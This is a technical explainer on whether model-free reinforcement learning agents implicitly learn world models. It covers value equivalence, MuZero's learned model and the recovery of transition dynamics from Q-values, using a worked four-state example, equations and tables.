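# Must capable model-free agents learn implicit world models? The theoretical arguments

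## What would it mean for a model-free agent to contain a world model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent can be a robot, a game-playing program or anything else that picks actions, and the environment is whatever those actions affect outside it. Many of the best-known algorithms are model-free, meaning the agent learns what to do, or how much reward to expect, without explicitly learning how its environment works. Several theorists have argued that such an agent may end up with a model of its environment anyway, and that a sufficiently capable agent must. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as a model and what it takes for an agent to contain one.

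### States, actions and values

At each time step the environment is in some state, s, and the agent takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a next state, s', and returns a reward, a single number. The transition function, P(s' | s, a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. In the standard setting, these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

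A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either one action or a probability for each action. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The return is the sum of these weighted rewards.

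The value of a state, V(s), is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. The Bellman equation ties these quantities together across time:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s', and r(s, a, s') is the reward for that transition. So a Q-value equals the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would take in s.

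The transition function appears on the right-hand side, which is one reason to suspect that accurate values carry information about the dynamics. But it appears inside a sum, and different transition probabilities can produce the same sum.

### A four-state environment

An environment with four states (S, L, R and G) and two actions (a and b) is enough to show the problem. The agent starts in S, where action a leads to L and action b leads to R. From either L or R, both actions lead to G, where the episode ends. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

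We can calculate the values by working backwards from G. The episode ends at G, so V(G) = 0. Any action in L earns 1 immediately, so V(L) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and likewise V(R) = 1. The step out of S earns nothing, so Q(S, a) = 0.9 × V(L) = 0.9 and Q(S, b) = 0.9 × V(R) = 0.9. V(S) is therefore 0.9 under any policy, because no choice in this environment affects the return.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q-value |
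|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | a | L | 0 | 0.9 |
| S | b | R | 0 | 0.9 |
| L | a or b | G | 1 | 1 |
| R | a or b | G | 1 | 1 |

An agent with exactly these Q-values cannot do better at its task. If we swap the two exits from S, so that a leads to R and b leads to L, the dynamics change but every Q-value stays the same.

### Learning with and without a model

Q-learning is a standard model-free algorithm that is simple enough to run by hand on this environment. It keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just tried part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest current estimate for the next state.

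Suppose all the estimates start at zero, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and the agent always takes action a. On the first pass, the step from S to L changes nothing because the estimates at L are still zero, and the step from L to G raises Q(L, a) to 0.5. On the second pass, the target for Q(S, a) is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Q(S, a) rises to 0.225, and Q(L, a) rises to 0.75. After enough passes, Q(S, a) settles close to 0.9 and Q(L, a) close to 1. The algorithm uses L once per pass to look up a number, but it never stores the fact that a leads from S to L.

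A table of estimates like this one has little room for a hidden model. In large environments, a neural network replaces the table. No designer specifies what the network's hidden layers contain, and they could hold much more than the Q-values the network outputs.

A model-based agent is either built to learn the dynamics or given them by its designers, and it uses them to work out its behaviour. In the four-state environment, it could count transitions to fill in the table's "next state" column, then compute the rest. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, does something similar on a much larger scale. It compresses its observations into a compact internal state and learns how that state changes under each action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how it then learns its behaviour entirely from trajectories imagined inside the learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement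 Learning* (2026) sets out a common architecture for such models, which combines a deterministic memory with a random component that captures uncertainty. The memory takes in the previous internal state and the last action, and the network uses the memory and the random component together to predict the observation and the reward.

Dreamer's designers decided where to put its world model, so nobody has to search for it. Any world model in a model-free agent would be implicit, meaning that the agent's policy, values or activations would determine it even though nobody built any part of the agent to be one.

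### A picture of the present and a model of change

"World model" has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term covers learned simulators, video generators and predictive models of dynamics, and that some people would extend it to policies. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in a way that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By this definition, almost any competent agent has a world model, since it must register at least something about the state it is in.

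Much of the disagreement is about whether a world model must represent dynamics or only state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, deliberately require only state. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. It contains a world model, in their sense, if some simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. The network need not represent where the robot would end up if it turned left. They leave the effects of actions to future work.

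Reinforcement learning researchers usually ask for more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation P̂ of the transition function whose error has a bound ε:

| P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a) | ≤ ε for every s, a and s'

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so any guess would qualify as a world model if ε were 1. With ε = 0.1, a world model of the four-state environment must assign a probability of at least 0.9 to the transition from S to L under action a. A network whose activations only distinguish S from L and R does not contain a world model under this definition, however cleanly it separates them, because it represents the current state but not the probabilities of the next one.

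Work on agents that infer their state from observations draws a similar distinction. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) excludes static representations, which encode what is there without modelling change, and requires the internal state to reflect the consequences of actions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) expresses this requirement as a comparison. In a good model, encoding the present observation and predicting forward from that code gives the same result as encoding the observation that follows the environment's actual step. In the small environment, applying the network's learned effect of action a to its code for S should give its code for L.

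The theorems about model-free agents are informative only under the stricter definition, as an older result shows. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published what is now called the good regulator theorem. Many readers take it to mean that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, but Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy could prescribe the same action in every state, so calling it a model would not imply that the agent had learned anything about its environment.

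### Identifiable, decodable, used

Even with "world model" pinned down, "contain" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

The dynamics are *identifiable* from an agent's policy or values if only one set of dynamics is consistent with them, even if it is hard to compute. If the agent is imperfect, the dynamics can at best be determined within some margin of error. Identifiability depends on the agent's outputs, so two networks with different internals but the same policy provide the same information about the environment. The four-state agent's Q-values don't identify the dynamics, because they fit two different environments equally well. Richens and colleagues prove that the dynamics can be identified from the choices alone of an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals.

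Dynamics are *decodable* if a simple trained map, known as a probe, can read them off the network's activations. The probe must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could do the modelling itself. Li and colleagues add that the dynamics should be attributed to the network only if no equally simple map could extract them from the raw input.

Neither property guarantees the other. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Anyone with access to its perfect answers could reconstruct how each move changes the board. Yet they think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game, since all it has is a long list. Conversely, a network trained on the four-state environment might carry a legible record in some hidden layer that a leads to L, even though this can't be inferred from its Q-values.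 Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a similar limitation, since an agent could learn a good model but plan badly with it, and its behaviour might then not reveal the model that a probe would find.

The strongest claim is that the agent *uses* the model to choose, so that altering the model would alter the choice. An agent that picks between actions a and b by tossing a coin could contain a readable record of where a leads, but that record would not affect its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they explicitly do not claim that the agent plans with it.

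Herbert, a robot from around 1990, shows how easily an observer can mistake effective behavior for evidence of a world model. It wandered around an MIT laboratory, picking up soda cans and carrying them back to where it had started. According to *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither. It kept no internal state for longer than three seconds. It found its way home with rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and it switched from its outbound rules to its homebound ones based on the distance between its fingers, which depended on whether they were holding a can. Someone who read those rules and knew that they worked could infer something about the layout of the corridors, but Herbert had no map to consult.

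### The world as its own best model

Herbert was part of an argument that Rodney Brooks, who ran the laboratory's mobile robot group, was making against robots such as Shakey, built at SRI in the late 1960s. These robots sensed their surroundings, built a model, planned inside it and only then moved. They were very slow, even in specially prepared rooms, and most of their computation went into perception and model-building. Brooks's first alternative, Allen, kept checking its sonar instead of building a model. Brooks reported that it did better on comparable tasks than the Cart, a model-building robot at Stanford, with much less computation. He summarized the lesson as "The world is its own best model," and wrote that complete internal models are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. He expected the approach to extend to human intelligence, but called that an empirical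 question.

The slogan is more sweeping than Brooks's actual position. Brooks complained that critics had wrongly read him as forbidding all representation. He allowed partial models that served a particular task, and he cited with approval a robot named Toto that built a map of landmarks and used it to navigate. He rejected a central, all-purpose model that a separate planner consults, but he did not obviously rule out a model spread through the machinery that produces behaviour, without any component storing it as such.

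Richens and colleagues grant that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks, but they argue that those agents contained models all along. On their account, any agent that can reliably achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, so training without an explicit model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one. Their result conflicts with Brooks's position less directly than they suggest, because the theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full and concerns agents that accept many different goals. Herbert observed the laboratory through a few noisy sensors, and its only task was to fetch cans.

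## How much of the environment does accurate value prediction require?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents competent at many goals. Most model-free agents learn values for a single reward function, so it matters how many different environments would fit the same values. The most precise answers come from work on model-based agents, in which researchers studied how much a learned model can leave out and still give correct values.

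### Models that give the same updates

A model with limited capacity can't predict everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should spend that capacity on whatever the agent will use the model for, which is often computing values. To do this, an agent repeats a calculation called the Bellman update. It starts with a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, perhaps just a guess. It then replaces the number at each state s with

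(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s') ]

The outer sum runs over actions, the inner sum runs over next states, and r(s, a) is the expected reward. Repeating the update brings the estimates closer to the true values of π, whatever function the agent starts from.

Grimm and colleagues treat a model as a set of rewards and transition probabilities. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

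T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

where T is the update under one model and T̃ the update under the other. The definition doesn't require the transition probabilities to match. They matter only through the averages of v that they produce.

Adding a policy to Π or a function to 𝒱 adds a test that a model must pass, so the class of models equivalent to the environment shrinks or stays the same. The true model always belongs to this class.

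Adding a function or policy does not always narrow the class of models. If the rewards are known and a model gives the right updates for two functions, it also gives the right updates for any weighted sum of them. A new function therefore narrows the class only if it is linearly independent of the others (no weighted sum of them produces it). Similarly, the update for a policy that mixes actions is a weighted average of the updates for the individual actions. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, a model that gives the right updates for |S| linearly independent functions, under each of the |A| policies that always take the same action, gives the right updates for all functions and policies.

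With both of these sets, only the true model remains. If a function is 1 at one state s' and 0 everywhere else, its update at s under the policy that always takes action a is r(s, a) + γP(s' | s, a). A model with the right rewards can match this update only if it also has the right probability P(s' | s, a). Weighted sums of any |S| linearly independent functions can produce such a function for every s'.

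For smaller sets, Grimm and colleagues bound the dimension of the class, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a model can vary without failing a test. For m independent policies and k independent functions, with the rewards known,

dimension ≤ |S| · ( |S||A| − mk )

The two numbers multiply because each function can provide information about every action that the policies cover. In the four-state environment, if G leads only to itself and the policies cover both actions, the bound is 24 for one function, 16 for two, 8 for three and 0 for four. With fewer policies than actions, the bound never reaches 0, because adding functions provides no information about an action that no policy covers.

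### Swapping the exits

The Q-values of an agent with one task provide a small set of tests for a model of the environment. Q(s, a) is the Bellman update of the agent's value function, V, at state s under a policy that takes action a there. A model fits the Q-values if it gives the right update of this one function for every state and action.

In the four-state environment, V is 0.9 at S, 1 at L and R, and 0 at G. If the expected reward for each state and action is fixed, the Q-values constrain the transition probabilities. Any action in L or R earns 1 and has a Q-value of 1, so the next state must have a value of 0, which means it must be G. Either action in S earns 0 and has a Q-value of 0.9, so the next state must have an average value of 1. No state has a value above 1, so all the probability must fall on L and R, but any split between them gives the same Q-values.

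| Model | Probability that a leads to L | Probability that b leads to L | Q(S, a) | Q(S, b) | Largest error in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Destinations swapped | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Random destinations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both actions lead to L | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the random model, for example, Q(S, a) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9. The last column shows the error that Richens and colleagues bound in their definition of a world model. The swapped model has the largest possible error by this measure, but its Q-values are exactly correct.

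An agent that planned with the swapped model would also arrive at the correct values, because L and R receive the same value as each other after the first Bellman update and every later one, whatever the starting function and policy. Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that applying a Bellman update to any function in some family always produces another function in that family. Then planning that starts from a function in the family gives the same solution with the true model as with any model that is value equivalent to it for all policies and for that family.

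One more function, equal to 1 at L and 0 elsewhere, is enough to separate the models. Its update at S under action a is 0.9 in the true environment, 0 in the swapped model and 0.45 in the random one. An agent could learn such a function from a second task in which reaching L mattered more than reaching R, which is why later arguments rely on diverse goals.

Two functions determine the dynamics here, although the general condition requires four. The dimension bound is also loose, because it allows 24 dimensions for a single function when only the two splits at S can vary.

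### A less accurate model with better decisions

The usual way to learn dynamics is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the transition probabilities that make the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues compare it with value equivalence in a three-state example. Every step into state 1 earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions a and b, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there.

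The model in this example is too simple to match the environment. It has one parameter per action, which sets the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2. The remaining probability is split evenly between states 1 and 3. Grimm and colleagues fit the model once by maximum likelihood and once by value equivalence, using the function that is 1 at state 1 and 0 elsewhere.

| Transition probabilities from state 1 | a to 1 | a to 2 | a to 3 | b to 1 | b to 2 | b to 3 |
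|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An agent that plans with the maximum-likelihood model wrongly chooses b, because 0.4 is greater than 0.3. With the value-equivalent model, it correctly chooses a. But the maximum-likelihood model describes the dynamics better. Its largest error is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the value-equivalent model, which puts half the probability on a transition that never happens.

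Grimm and colleagues ran larger comparisons in Four Rooms, a grid with 68 states; Catch, a game with 250 states in which a paddle catches a falling ball; and Cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They collected a million transitions by acting at random, then trained models of limited capacity using either value equivalence or maximum likelihood. They used each model to find a policy and scored that policy in the real environment, with 30 runs per setting. In Four Rooms and Catch, when they built 𝒱 from the value functions of random policies, value equivalence beat maximum likelihood in every setting they highlight, and its lead was largest when the models had the least capacity. Value equivalence also did better on the whole in Catch and Cart-pole when they drew the functions in 𝒱 from those the agent could represent. The limits on capacity matter here because a maximum-likelihood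 model with enough capacity and data could match the environment.

### Proper value equivalence

A single Bellman update looks one step ahead. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, extend the definition to k steps, so that a model only has to agree with the environment after k updates in a row. It can be wrong about the steps in between if the errors cancel out by the end. As k grows without limit, the starting function stops mattering, because repeated updates converge to the policy's true values from any starting point. The only remaining requirement is that every policy in Π has the same values in the model as in the environment:

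Ṽ_π(s) = V_π(s) for every π in Π and every state s

This is *proper value equivalence*. It no longer requires choosing a set of functions, and it is much more permissive. Only the true model matches the environment's one-step updates for all policies and all functions, but many models can satisfy proper value equivalence even if Π contains every policy. In the four-state environment, all policies have the same values, so every model in the table of swapped exits satisfies it.

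Planning with a model that passes for all policies still yields an optimal policy. Every finite environment has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it picks one action in each state. If the model gives every deterministic policy its true values, these policies have the same ranking in the model as in the environment, so the best one in the model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee can fail if Π omits even one deterministic policy, since that policy might be the only optimal one.

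Grimm and colleagues also show that a model can get an entire component of the state wrong. Suppose each state consists of two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. In a video game, y could be the scenery behind the action. They construct a model in which x changes exactly as it does in the environment, while y always moves to a fixed setting y₀ and stays there. In the Bellman equation, the transition probabilities multiply V(x'), which is the same for every next y, so summing over y gives the same result however y changes, and all the values stay correct. Each choice of y₀ gives one such model. In the four-state environment, the corresponding model is the one in which both actions lead to L.

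A model that predicts values accurately can have even less accurate dynamics if its rewards can also differ from the real ones. One construction in the paper compares a ring of states, each leading to the next, with a "false ring" in which each state leads only to itself. In a ring of two states, suppose leaving the first earns 1, leaving the second earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The states then have values of about 5.26 and 4.74. A false ring with rewards of about 0.526 and 0.474 gives the same values.

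Learned models can have similar errors. Grimm and colleagues trained models on a 104-state version of Four Rooms to match the environment's values for 100,000 sampled policies. When they followed the environment's optimal policy in a randomly chosen model, many of the moves were diagonal, which the real environment doesn't allow.

### What this means for model-free agents

Both papers recommend value equivalence for building models, because a designer can save capacity by letting the model be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the values. But the same results are a problem for the claim that a capable model-free agent must contain a world model, because they show that perfect values on a narrow task can fit many environments, including some with completely different transitions. Any argument that the dynamics can be recovered from an agent's values therefore needs a further assumption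 about the environment or the range of tasks. For example, in an environment with 1,000 states and known rewards, each Q-value gives only one equation for the 999 unknown transition probabilities of its state and action.

Values still carry some information about the dynamics. In the four-state environment, the Q-values and rewards together rule out a model in which action a leads directly from S to G. They also show that both actions lead to G from L and from R. The missing information concerns differences between states of equal value.

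The results concern only what can be identified from the values a network predicts, so they also do not rule out that the dynamics can be decoded from its hidden layers.

### MuZero's learned model

MuZero is a useful test of what this kind of training produces. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, in Go, chess and shogi. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. MuZero chooses an action by searching through possible action sequences inside its learned model.

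MuZero's designers built in a component for the dynamics, so it isn't model-free. But its original training objective penalises errors in the rewards, values and policies that the model predicts along a stretch of real play, without ever comparing a predicted hidden state with what the agent observes next. The resulting model therefore shows how much of the dynamics an agent learns from these signals alone.

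In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues connect this objective to their theory using a simplified loss:

loss = Σ [ (V_{t+k} − v(z_k))² + (r_{t+k} − r̃(z_k))² ]

The sum runs over k from 0 to K, the number of steps the model runs forward. The hidden state after k model steps is z_k, v(z_k) and r̃(z_k) are the predicted value and reward, r_{t+k} is the actual reward, and V_{t+k} is a target that combines later rewards with a value estimate. Grimm and colleagues prove that the square of the model's proper value-equivalence error for MuZero's current policy is at most a constant times the average loss, so if the loss falls to zero, the error must too.

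The proof uses the fact that the average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error. It also assumes that the largest error in the value estimates is at most a constant multiple of the typical error in the states the agent visits. Finally, it treats the value estimates from the search as equal to those from the network.

The bound covers one policy, but safe planning requires the right values for every deterministic policy. To narrow the gap, Grimm and colleagues stored MuZero's past policies and trained the model to predict their values as well. Across 57 Atari games this improved the final scores overall (p = 0.044), but the effect varied widely between games. The average score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000 in Road Runner and fell from about 6,600 to 4,200 in Amidar.

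MuZero is trained to learn a value-equivalent model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes its model that way. But He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the trained models fell short of value equivalence. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards actually earned.

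For MuZero's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew with the horizon, even within the 5 or 10 steps the models were trained on. He and colleagues conclude that the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their training data.

MuZero's learned models were less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also tested how well models from one point in training evaluated the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. An agent can't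 find a better policy by planning if its model undervalues that policy.

The planning experiments support this. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to steer the search towards promising actions. He et al. removed this guidance and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so success depended much more on the model. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout, where it only matched the policy alone. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

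These results are evidence that MuZero learns neither a value-equivalent model nor a full world model, since an agent with accurate transition probabilities and rewards could predict the return of any action sequence, including the ones it never chooses. According to He and colleagues, MuZero's model may serve mainly as a more powerful way to represent values and policies. Their evidence comes from three deterministic environments and doesn't cover variants with additional training objectives. EfficientZero, for example, also trains the model to predict its next hidden state, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

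### When the environment is random

Randomness creates another problem for models trained on values. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) study a family of methods that includes MuZero's. The ideal objective compares the average value of the next state under the model with its average value in the environment. A model with no error on this objective is value equivalent for the value function used. In practice, training has to use samples, and it may compare the value of one next state drawn from the model with the value of one drawn from the environment.

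For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and a model gives the better state probability p. The value of a state sampled from the model differs from the value of one sampled from the environment with probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is also the expected squared error. This error is smallest at p = 1, so training pushes the model towards the wrong dynamics and an average value of 1 instead of 0.7.

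Voelcker and colleagues show that the sampled loss contains an extra term equal to the variance of the values that the model predicts, so minimising the loss favours models with too little randomness. They correct this by drawing at least two next states from the model, estimating the variance from them and subtracting it from the loss.

MuZero's loss has a further flaw because it also trains the value function. When the model and the environment are both stochastic, they can move from the same state to different successors. The loss then pulls the value of one successor towards the value of the other, even though their true values may differ greatly. This can distort the value function even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using their corrected loss for the model and an ordinary value-learning loss for the value function.

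A model without randomness avoids the variance problem, and they prove that such a model can be enough for correct one-step value predictions in a random environment. If action a in the four-state environment really led to L or R with equal probability, a model in which it always led to L would still give the right Q-value. In their experiments, models with randomness still performed better in some environments.

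Ordinary model-free value learning is the case in the same family of methods where the model runs forward for zero steps. Voelcker and colleagues find that its loss is free of these biases in deterministic and random environments. The loss also provides no training signal for a model, so any dynamics that a model-free agent learns must come from elsewhere in its training.

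## When can the dynamics be computed from an agent's Q-values?

Q-learning solves the Bellman equation for the Q-values. Once the Q-values are known, the same equation can be solved for the transition probabilities. The solution is not unique in the four-state environment, because swapping the exits from S changes no Q-value. In other environments it is unique surprisingly often, and a small change to the rewards or a few extra goals can be enough to make it unique.

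### Solving for the next state

In a deterministic environment, each action in each state leads to a single next state s', so the sum in the Bellman equation has only one term. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges it to

V(s') = [ Q(s, a) − r(s, a) ] / γ

If we know the rewards and the discount factor, the right-hand side gives the value of the next state. The next state is then whichever state has that value. This works for the values of any policy, not just an optimal one.

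The method can identify every next state only if no two states have the same value. In the four-state environment, L and R have the same value, so the method can't determine whether an action in S leads to L or R.

Learned Q-values contain errors, so near-ties also cause trouble. Adamczyk calls a value function δ-separable if the values of any two states differ by more than δ. Suppose every Q-value is off by at most η. The estimated value of each candidate state is then off by at most η, and the value we are looking for is off by at most η/γ. The closest candidate is still the right one if these errors add up to less than half the gap, which means

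η < δ / (2 + 2/γ)

With γ = 0.9, the errors must be smaller than about 24% of δ.

In a continuous environment there is no smallest gap between values, so Adamczyk requires the values to change at some minimum rate κ:

| V(s₁) − V(s₂) | > κ | s₁ − s₂ | for any two different states

This is a *reverse-Lipschitz* condition (the ordinary Lipschitz condition sets a maximum rate of change). The error in the inferred next state is then at most (1 + γ)η / (γκ), so steeper value functions give better models. But the condition is very demanding. If the states lie on a line, V must either rise or fall along the whole line. In two or more dimensions, no continuous value function can satisfy the condition, because any such function has the same value at many points.

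Adamczyk tested the method on an empty 5×5 grid, with a random reward between −1 and 1 for each cell. With precise Q-values, the method found the correct next cell for every state and action. Its accuracy fell as the Q-values became less precise, in line with the threshold.

The random rewards matter because, if the only reward came from reaching one cell, all cells at the same distance from it would have the same optimal value. As Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, we could then work out whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of the equally distant cells it reaches. Adamczyk suggests using several value functions. Each one narrows the next state down to a set of candidates, and the true next state must be in all of these sets.

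### One equation per goal

Letcher and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory of goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as an input and have Q-values for each goal. Each goal g has a reward function r(s', g) that depends on the state the agent enters. Entering s' is therefore worth

M(s', g) = r(s', g) + γ V(s', g)

in total, without the second term if the episode ends at s'. The Bellman equation becomes

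Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s' | s, a) M(s', g)

For a given state and action, there is one such equation per goal. The unknown probabilities are the same in all of them, because a new goal changes the rewards but not the environment. The equations form a linear system, M P(· | s, a) = Q(s, a), where M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state.

Suppose the four-state agent also learns a second goal, which is to reach L, with a reward of 1 and the end of the episode on arrival. M is then:

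| Goal | Entering S | Entering L | Entering R | Entering G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach G | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Reach L | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the new goal, S has value 0.9 because the agent can reach L from it, while R and G have value 0 because the agent cannot reach L from either. The Q-values for action a in S are (0.9, 1), which match only the column for L. Those for action b are (0.9, 0), which match only the column for R. Swapping the exits would now change the Q-values.

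A different reward can also distinguish L from R, without a second goal. Suppose the original task also pays a bonus of 0.05 for entering R. If the agent acts optimally, entering S, L, R and G is worth 0.855, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Because these values all differ, we can infer from Q(S, a) = 0.9 that a leads to L, and from Q(S, b) = 0.95 that b leads to R. V(L) and V(R) are still equal, so Adamczyk's formula would not separate them. The bonus helps only because we know that it comes from entering R.

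Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal is enough in any finite deterministic environment for *almost all* reward functions. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible rewards. If two columns of M are equal, almost any small change to the rewards makes them different. Adding random noise to the rewards therefore makes the dynamics identifiable with probability 1.

However, designers don't choose rewards at random, and they often use sparse rewards, which are 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. These can easily be among the exceptions, as in the original four-state task. A poster from the same project, *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, claims that dense rewards force Q-learning agents to encode world models but that sparse rewards may not.

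The Q-values must also be accurate enough. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two columns of M, adding up the absolute differences over all goals. Let η now be the largest total error, over all goals, in the Q-values for any state and action. Letcher and colleagues show that choosing the closest column always gives the right next state if

η < Δ / ( 2(1 + γm) )

where m is the number of actions. Once η reaches Δ/2, every method fails in the worst case. If there is only one goal, or if the agent follows the same policy for every goal, the m drops out of the formula. In the bonus example, the closest columns are S and L, which differ by 0.045, so errors of up to about 0.012 are safe. With a bonus of 0.001 the dynamics would still be identifiable, but the guarantee would cover only errors below 0.0003.

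### Random transitions

When an action can lead to several states, its Q-values are a weighted average of the columns of M, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose that action a now leads from S to L with probability 0.7 and to R with probability 0.3. Its Q-values are 0.9 for reaching G and 0.7 for reaching L, but two goals are no longer enough to identify the probabilities:

| | S | L | R | G |
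|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of entering, goal G | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value of entering, goal L | 0.63 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True probability | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Alternative probability | 0.1 | 0.637 | 0.173 | 0.09 |

For the goal of reaching L, the alternative gives the correct value, 0.1 × 0.63 + 0.637 × 1 = 0.7, and it also gives 0.9 for reaching G. The two goals and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 provide only three equations for four unknowns. A third goal, to reach R, would provide the fourth equation needed to determine the probabilities.

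In general, Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, having as many goals as states is enough to identify the dynamics, again for almost all reward functions. They also give a condition for particular reward functions. Goals *span* the state space if they include as many linearly independent reward functions as there are states. A common choice that does this is one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for being there. With spanning goals, the Q-values identify the dynamics for all but a finite number of discount factors, whether the policies are fixed or optimal.

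The exceptions arise because the agent follows a different policy for each goal, which can make the equations redundant. In one three-state example, this happens only when the discount factor γ is 1/√2, and slightly changing γ or the policies removes the redundancy. There are no exceptions if the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the solution is robust to errors. Letcher and colleagues show that for each state and action, the total error in the recovered probabilities is at most

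‖M⁺‖₁ (1 + γm) η

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which generalises the ordinary inverse to matrices that may not have one, and its norm measures how much it can magnify an error. This can be a lot. In the random four-state environment with all three goals, suppose that Q(S, a) for reaching G is 0.89 instead of 0.9 and everything else is exact. The recovered probabilities are then about 0.27 for S, 0.53 for L, 0.06 for R and 0.14 for G. An error of 0.01 in one Q-value has created a 27% chance of staying put. By contrast, if there is one goal per state and the agent follows the same policy for all of them, the total error is at most 4η / (1 − 2η) for η below 0.5. An error of 0.01 in the Q-values then causes an error of about 0.04 at most.

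Many environments are random but local, meaning that each action can lead to only a few states. If each action has at most N possible next states, then for almost all rewards, N − 1 goals are enough to compute the dynamics when we know which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough when we don't. In the four-state environment, if we knew that a leads only to L or R, the goal of reaching L would be enough, because its Q-value of 0.7 is the probability that a leads to L.

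More policies or discount factors can't generally make up for having only one reward function. Suppose an action leads at random to one of three states that the agent can never leave, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step. Their values are 0, 1/(1 − γ) and 2/(1 − γ), whatever the policy. The middle value is the average of the other two for every γ, so we can move equal amounts of probability from the outer states to the middle one without changing any Q-value. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any reward function on four or more states, there are environments whose dynamics can't be identified even from the Q-values for all policies and all discount factors.

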